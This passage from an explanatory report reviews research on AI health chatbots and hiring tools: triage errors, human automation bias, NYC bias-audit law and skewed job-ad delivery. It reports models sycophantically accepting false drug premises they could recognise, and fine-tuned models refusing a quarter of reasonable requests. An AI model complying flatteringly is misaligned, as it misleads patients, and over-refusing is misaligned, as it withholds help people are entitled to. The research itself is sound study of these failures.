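| Invented clinical detail | Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
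| Invented clinical detail | GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| False premise about a drug | GPT-4o | 100% | 6% at most |
| False premise about a drug | GPT-4 | 100% | 6% at most |
| False premise about a drug | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 38% at most |
| False premise about a drug | Llama3-70B | 58% | 8% at most |

Chen and colleagues call this sycophancy because the models complied despite having the knowledge to recognize the false premise. The effect of the hints supports this interpretation. Telling GPT-4o that it could refuse raised its rejections from none to 31 of 50, without giving it any new information about drugs. But the test measures only one kind of sycophancy. The user gives an instruction and never argues, so the results don't show whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a patient insists that it is wrong, as Winters's lawyers allege ChatGPT tended to do.

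The hints are also hard to use outside an experiment. A patient who knew to ask the model to check whether two drugs are the same would probably not need to ask the question. A developer could add a general warning to every conversation, but Omar and colleagues' results suggest that many errors would remain.

Further training worked better. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals, then tested it on cancer drugs that weren't in the training set. It rejected all 100 illogical requests, up from 12 before the training, and gave the correct reason in 79. The training also made it more likely to reject false premises about singers, writers and places. However, it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a trained version of Llama3-8B complied with only 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models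 explained their refusals, but being refused one sensible question in four would be a considerable nuisance for patients.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted their falsehood on the internet instead. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. They also posted fake research papers about it. Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake, because, according to Mind Matters, one included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and the text included the words "this entire paper is made up".

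Chatbots nevertheless described the condition as real. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Microsoft Copilot called it a "rare condition" in April 2024, that Perplexity gave figures for how common it was, and that ChatGPT suggested it to people who had only asked about their eyelids. Some chatbots had improved by 2026. Three researchers in India made the same mistake and cited the fake papers in a medical journal, which later retracted their article, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

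We can't calculate an error rate for this experiment, with or without a warning prompt, because the reports omit how many times anyone asked. The falsehood was also unusually easy to spread, since no genuine page about bixonimania contradicted the fake ones. Thousands of accurate pages would contradict a false claim about asthma. The hoax is therefore most relevant to rare diseases, for which a chatbot may find only one or two sources.

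### Weighing errors by harm

A missed case of ketoacidosis matters far more than an unnecessary appointment for a sore throat. In Doshi's score for risky language, each risky phrase has a weight that depends on how much harm it could do. For example, discouraging someone from seeking care weighs more than a general remark about urgency. The score is

risk = (sum of the weights of all risky phrases) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens)).

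The division prevents long answers from scoring high just because they contain more phrases, but it also makes padded answers look safer. Suppose an answer contains one dangerous instruction with a weight of 2. With natural logarithms, it scores 0.49 if the answer is 20 tokens long and 0.32 if it is 200 tokens long, although a patient who follows the instruction is in the same danger in both cases.

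Doshi tested the score on 200 invented patient questions with three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old and very small language model. The largest version gave instructions about treatment in 31 per cent of its answers and advice about urgency in 34 per cent, against about 2 per cent for each in the middle-sized version. The higher rates might be an improvement, because some of the questions described chest tightness or a severe headache with blurred vision. Doshi therefore also measures how closely an answer relates to the question, to pick out risky language that has little to do with it, though a relevant answer can still be wrong.

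When the correct advice is known, researchers can weigh the errors directly. Yamin and colleagues do this for emergency referrals. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M the cost of missing an emergency, and N the cost of a needless referral. Staying at home has an expected cost of p × M, and going to the emergency department has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. Referral is therefore the better choice when

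p > N/(N + M).

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making a needless referral, the chatbot should refer anyone whose chance of needing emergency care is above one in eleven. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to one in two.

The choice of weights can reverse a comparison between chatbots. Yamin and colleagues tested three stronger models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5, on the Mount Sinai vignettes. The models caught 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12 to 28 per cent of the other patients. The table compares ChatGPT Health with a hypothetical model that has the worst figure from each range.

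| | Missed emergencies (of 64) | Needless referrals (of 512) | Total cost if both count 1 | Total cost if a miss counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 | about 50 | 83 | 215 |
| Hypothetical model | 4 | 143 | 147 | 163 |

ChatGPT Health looks better if all errors count equally, but worse if a missed emergency counts more than about 3.2 times as much as a needless referral. Most doctors would probably set the ratio well above that for ketoacidosis. But needless referrals also crowd emergency departments and lead to bills and unnecessary tests, and a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would soon lose its users' trust. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more.

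A developer can change the balance between missed emergencies and needless referrals with a sentence in the prompt. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies without making more needless referrals. They infer that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from how it weighed the two errors by default, and less from a lack of medical knowledge. This can't fully explain the under-triage, because ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals. The researchers couldn't see ChatGPT Health's hidden instructions, and several of them worked at Microsoft, which offers a competing health chatbot.

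This account also helps explain why the format mattered so much. The asthma and ketoacidosis cases are close to the boundary between "today" and "now", so a small change in the prompt can switch a model's answer from one to the other. The textbook emergencies are far from that boundary, and ChatGPT Health got them right every time.

### Progress since 2024

The evidence that medical errors have become rarer since 2024 is mixed. In the most encouraging result, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 missed at most 6 per cent of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test, against 52 per cent for ChatGPT Health. But this mostly compares large models with a small one, and it depends on the same four vignettes. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical professionals, missed 12.5 per cent on the same test, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues. All its misses were in the versions without test results.

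Differences within a model family are smaller. In the psychiatric test, the share of emergencies identified was 7 percentage points higher for the newer version of Claude Sonnet than for the older one, and 4 points higher for the newer version of Grok. It was the same for the two GPT-5 models and 4 points lower for the newer Gemini Pro. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these differences amount to one or two vignettes. Accuracy across all levels of urgency rose by 25 points for Gemini Pro and 7 for Grok, and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.

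GPT-5 may be no better than GPT-4o at resisting planted falsehoods. Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up to Omar and colleagues' study found that, when given no warning, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o. Stronger models released since these tests may do better.

OpenAI's test, HealthBench, covers a much wider range of situations than emergency triage. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 262 doctors listed kinds of health conversation, OpenAI generated 5,000 prompts from the list, and graders score each answer against a set of criteria. A higher score means that answers meet more of the criteria, but it doesn't measure how often answers are dangerously wrong, because an answer can gain points for clear explanations and still leave out the instruction to call an ambulance. High scores on simpler tests can also be misleading.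 In research cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, models scored 84 to 90 per cent on tests of medical knowledge but 45 to 69 per cent on tests of medical practice.

Patients may also be using something other than the model that earned a high score. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 customised versions of ChatGPT offering medical help in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can publish their own versions. They gave 1,500 of these a clinical scenario from a medical exam, repeated it five times, and had a language model grade the answers. Between 25 and 30 per cent scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy, though that cut-off is arbitrary and a single exam scenario is a narrow test. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with users' reviews, so picking the most popular one would not have made a patient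 safer.

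## Experiments with people using the systems

The tests of medical answers and the résumé audits scored a model's output directly. But a patient, doctor or recruiter usually reads that output before anyone acts on it, and might catch a mistake. They might also accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. To find out which happens, researchers have given people AI advice, sometimes deliberately wrong, and recorded their decisions.

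### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) provides the best evidence on patients. The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

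The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
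|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of its responses did so. It was also more likely to name the most serious conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, which matters more for safety. About 43 per cent of all responses were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. GPT-4o users were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

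None of the participants was ill, and each earned £2.25. A person in pain might read the answer more carefully or describe their symptoms less well. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which the NHS website has good pages, so a model might compare better with the website on a rare disease.

All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, concluded in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her conclusion for the models it tested, but it can't show whether the conclusion holds for those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues write that it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how the model performs alone and how it performs with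 a person.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a larger trial with a newer model, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the trial compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The team does not appear to have published its results.

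### Where the information was lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition more than 90 per cent of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. One participant playing a patient with gallstones never wrote where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

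Doctors gather information by asking patients about their history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients. Patients can also pass on a misleading opinion. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding relatives or friends who played down the symptoms raised the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases (odds ratio 11.7, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care.

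Participants also overlooked relevant suggestions, naming a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. An average conversation contained 2.2 possible conditions, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39 per cent were relevant, barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to have relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

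The models' inconsistency made choosing harder. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed, which may explain the difference. But a doctor would have asked about this, and the symptoms both participants reported can also mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even without the missing detail. The participant who received it had no particular reason to doubt it.

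Testing a model on simulated patients would be much cheaper for developers than testing it on real people. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even doctors, who know far more than patients and should be better at spotting bad answers. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from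 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language-model advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the others.

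Those averages include three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. On the same assumption, the loss among those who did would be about 40 points.

But the comparison group in the Pakistan trial received correct advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. The trial had no group without AI to separate the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below it. Wrong advice therefore probably caused at least some of the loss in Pakistan.

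Showing doctors the reasons for an AI recommendation may not help much. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Warnings about individual recommendations worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the errors.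 Other models have a good chance of detecting a planted mistake, but they were trained on much the same text as ChatGPT and may share the mistakes it makes by itself.

### Weighing the help against the harm

The advice in these trials was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would expect from a good model. Such trials can measure how people respond to an error, but not whether using the model does more harm than good.

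In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested doctors with an AI system whose errors they left uncorrected. They built the system, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations, and ran it on Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

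When only CORA was right, doctors switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3 per cent. When only the doctor was right, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35.4 per cent. Let a be the number of cases in which only the model is right and b the number in which only the doctor is. The net gain in correct answers is then roughly

0.643a − 0.354b.

With a = 171 and b = 48, the predicted gain is 93. The actual gain was 87, because the doctors also dropped six right answers that CORA had agreed with. At these rates of switching, the model would do net harm if b were more than about 1.8 times a. Planting errors raises b, so the same readiness to switch can produce a loss in one experiment and a gain in another. A model can also help a weak doctor but harm an expert, because the expert makes fewer mistakes for it to correct and has more right answers for it to overturn.

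Doctors were more likely to change their answers when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer. They adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when they saw such support, against 34 per cent otherwise. When CORA was wrong, they kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already been persuaded and then read the sources generously. Still, the finding weakens the case for retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, since people want citations so that they can check an answer.

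When a model is rarely wrong, even a careless reviewer lets few errors through. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without an image model that erred in 120 of 5,264 observations. They became less accurate after seeing the model's prediction in 32 observations (0.6 per cent), and more accurate in a larger number.

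The trials summarised in *AI Consilium* do not reliably show that a doctor with a model beats the model alone, a result we would expect if doctors were good at catching the model's errors. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A second trial by Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI help improved diagnosis whether it served as the first opinion or the second. The combination did not clearly beat the model alone in either of the later trials.

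Doctors at work may be more independent of AI than doctors in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, though the comparison would miss a few harmful mistakes among many ordinary notes.

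### Wording and confidence

A person may also follow a model because of how it writes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, rated their confidence, read a model's analysis and could then revise both. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent over 939 responses, and with each of the eight models, participants corrected more answers than they spoiled. With GPT-5.1, they changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4 per cent. Nobody using Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the average rate of such changes across the models was 2.81 per cent.

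Confidence rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in only 5 per cent. More than two in five final answers were still wrong, so a model that prompted doubt when it was warranted should have lowered confidence more often. When the researchers classified the reasons people gave for their changes, the most common pattern, at 59 per cent, was deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the harm to wording rather than false content. In one example, the model warned that earwax might be causing hearing loss the patient had not noticed, and the participant gave up a correct answer. Even when the model's answer was correct, participants who had started with the right answer changed it to a wrong one 5.6 per cent of the time. But the researchers varied the language while holding the facts constant only with simulated decision-makers, not with people, so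 the evidence that wording alone misleads clinicians is still weak. The participants' low initial scores also suggest that few were experienced doctors.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

In the main hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. Most participants had little or no hiring experience.

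In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and student or heritage associations signalled race. All the candidates in the main comparison were men, and 40 other people had checked that the work histories were about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by choosing two people from it and one from the other.

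The first round had no AI recommendations, and the other three had simulated ones that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real embedding models had ranked such résumés. The table gives the probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
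| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the others | 9% | 14% |

Without biased recommendations, participants showed no significant preference between White and non-White candidates. With moderate bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the software's. When the bias was complete, they resisted a little but still followed the software 85 to 91 per cent of the time. They followed it whichever group it favoured, so their own prejudice can't explain the result. A low opinion of the recommendations gave only limited protection. Among participants who rated them as low quality, seeing only non-White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs still cut the probability of choosing a majority of White candidates by 45 percentage points.

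The experiment probably exaggerates how far a recruiter would follow a recommendation to pick a worse candidate. These candidates were equally good, so accepting the suggestion did not mean choosing someone worse, and a participant who had to break a tie in four minutes might reasonably use it. Participants also did not always pay attention. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which the researchers excluded along with 429 rounds affected by an error in the recommendations. But many real applicants are also close in quality, and in those cases a small influence can decide who gets the interview.

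Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. Workplaces use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13 per cent away from racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift was in which group people favoured for which kind of job. The experiment found no significant evidence that the test made people less likely to follow the software, so it offers only weak support for using bias training to protect against a biased tool.

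### What a reviewer can check

Doctors are in a much better position than patients to check a chatbot's medical advice. A doctor can examine the patient and order a test, and may see the patient again if the diagnosis was wrong. A patient at home has only the symptoms and the chatbot's answer, and usually asked because they couldn't judge the matter themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research which found that people tend to defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so the patient who most needs to catch an error may be the least likely to try.

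Wilson and colleagues' participants saw every candidate, including those the software had passed over. Real recruiters often read only the top of a ranked list, so even those who can judge a résumé well may never see some suitable candidates. In the earlier example, a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. If a fair recruiter reads only those 48 applications and interviews half of each sex, 15 men and 9 women get interviews, and the ratio is still 0.60. To restore equality, the recruiter would have to prefer the remaining women because of their sex, which could itself be disparate treatment. Even a careful reading of the 48 résumés would not reveal that the other 152 contained more suitable women than men. To discover that the tool had favored men, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected applications or compare selection rates.

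Only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by members of the research team, argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias. The team's experiment supports this for reviewers who see one small batch at a time with no warning. It doesn't rule out that reviewers could correct the bias if they had selection rates, case-specific warnings or enough time. The medical trials give no reason to remove doctors, who rejected about two-thirds of CORA's harmful suggestions, but they show that having a reviewer can't substitute for a low error rate in the model.

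Little of this research covers long-term use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Early mistakes can make people sceptical of a tool, while months of good recommendations may make checking seem pointless. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw recommendations in three rounds, and the doctors in Pakistan had six cases, so neither experiment can show how carefully a recruiter or doctor checks recommendations after a year with the same software.

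## Measurements of hiring tools in use

Researchers need an employer's records to measure how a hiring tool treats real applicants, but employers seldom have a reason to share them. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. In late 2024 the city still appeared to be the only place in the United States with such a requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024).

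### What a New York bias audit measures

The law bans employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes the required calculations in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary with the number of applicants in each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

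The employer must make sure an audit takes place, though the vendor may arrange it. The auditor can't work for either company or have a direct financial interest in either, but the city doesn't approve auditors. This law doesn't require employers to act on the results, so it allows them to keep using a tool that gets a very bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large disparity. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow a bell curve, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second score above the median, so the ratio of these rates is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold.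 If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.60.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A firm that supplied 200 of the 100,000 applications in a pool could reject every Black applicant without visibly changing the published ratio. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could provide no evidence about the age discrimination claim against Workday.

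### How employers decide whether the law applies

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or shop jobs. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

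An employer without a published audit may still be complying with the law. It may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. For example, a firm that gives a model's score 40 per cent of the weight, and experience and education 30 per cent each, needs an audit, but a firm that uses the same model and weights all three equally doesn't. People outside the firms can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

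The law also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, so a feature such as Workday's Fetch, which looks through past applicants for a new opening, would probably not need an audit.

Employers with the worst results have the most to gain from this discretion. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it.

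The auditors' impressions are weak evidence of how common bias is, because they came from interviews rather than a count, and auditors benefit if employers worry about bias. But they are good evidence that some employers withhold audits. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. The published audits probably understate bias, and nobody can calculate by how much.

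### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of these audits.

Much of the difference from the earlier count of nine ratios in 386 may come from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the rate in the earlier count, about 42 per cent of audits would include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be chance results from small groups. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women overall. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a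 non-White group at less than four-fifths of the White rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

Missing data make all these ratios less reliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x other applicants did not state their race, the group's true selection rate is between

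s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45 per cent, and 50 per cent of the most selected group. The published ratio of these rates would be 0.90. If another 100 applicants left the race question blank, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30 to 63 per cent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. The method assumes the extreme case that everyone who left the question blank belonged to the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these people had the same racial mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer missing race data from names or other details.

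An auditor may use test data instead of real applicants' records when an employer has too few of them, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, and random scores tend to look fair however biased the tool is.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the department had found one.

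The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so neither count includes an employer that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know about, so an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt still runs little risk.

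### Who sees a job advert

Bias audits count only people who apply, but software can disadvantage people earlier by deciding who sees a job advert. If a platform shows an advert mostly to men, few women will apply, but the employer's screening tool could still have a perfect impact ratio.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought Facebook adverts for 11 kinds of job, with the same target audience, budget and running time. Facebook's software chose who in that audience saw each advert. In the most extreme cases, the people shown the adverts were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the adverts were competing for the same people at the same time.

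Facebook seems to have predicted who would be interested before anyone had reacted. In another test, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still showed the "male" squares to more men, which suggests that its software had classified the pictures automatically. An advert's budget also affected who saw it. The audience for identical adverts was more than 55 per cent male on a very low budget and less than 45 per cent male on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

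Differences in qualifications could explain why Facebook shows adverts for timber jobs to more men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation by advertising pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications at companies employing different proportions of men and women. For example, 98 per cent of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the software considered only qualifications, both adverts should have reached the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

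| Job | More men in the workforce | More women in the workforce | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3, borderline |

On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one, and the Nvidia advert a larger share than the Netflix one. The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to respond. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each job. An employer can therefore reduce the skew, but not remove it, by choosing the more neutral setting.

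The LinkedIn result is less certain. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from location, and LinkedIn withheld the location of 31 to 43 per cent of viewers. Both studies are several years old, so neither shows how the platforms deliver adverts now.

On 10 October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts treats users differently according to their sex. It called this indirect discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. The campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations had brought the complaint, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

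### Algorithms that improved hiring

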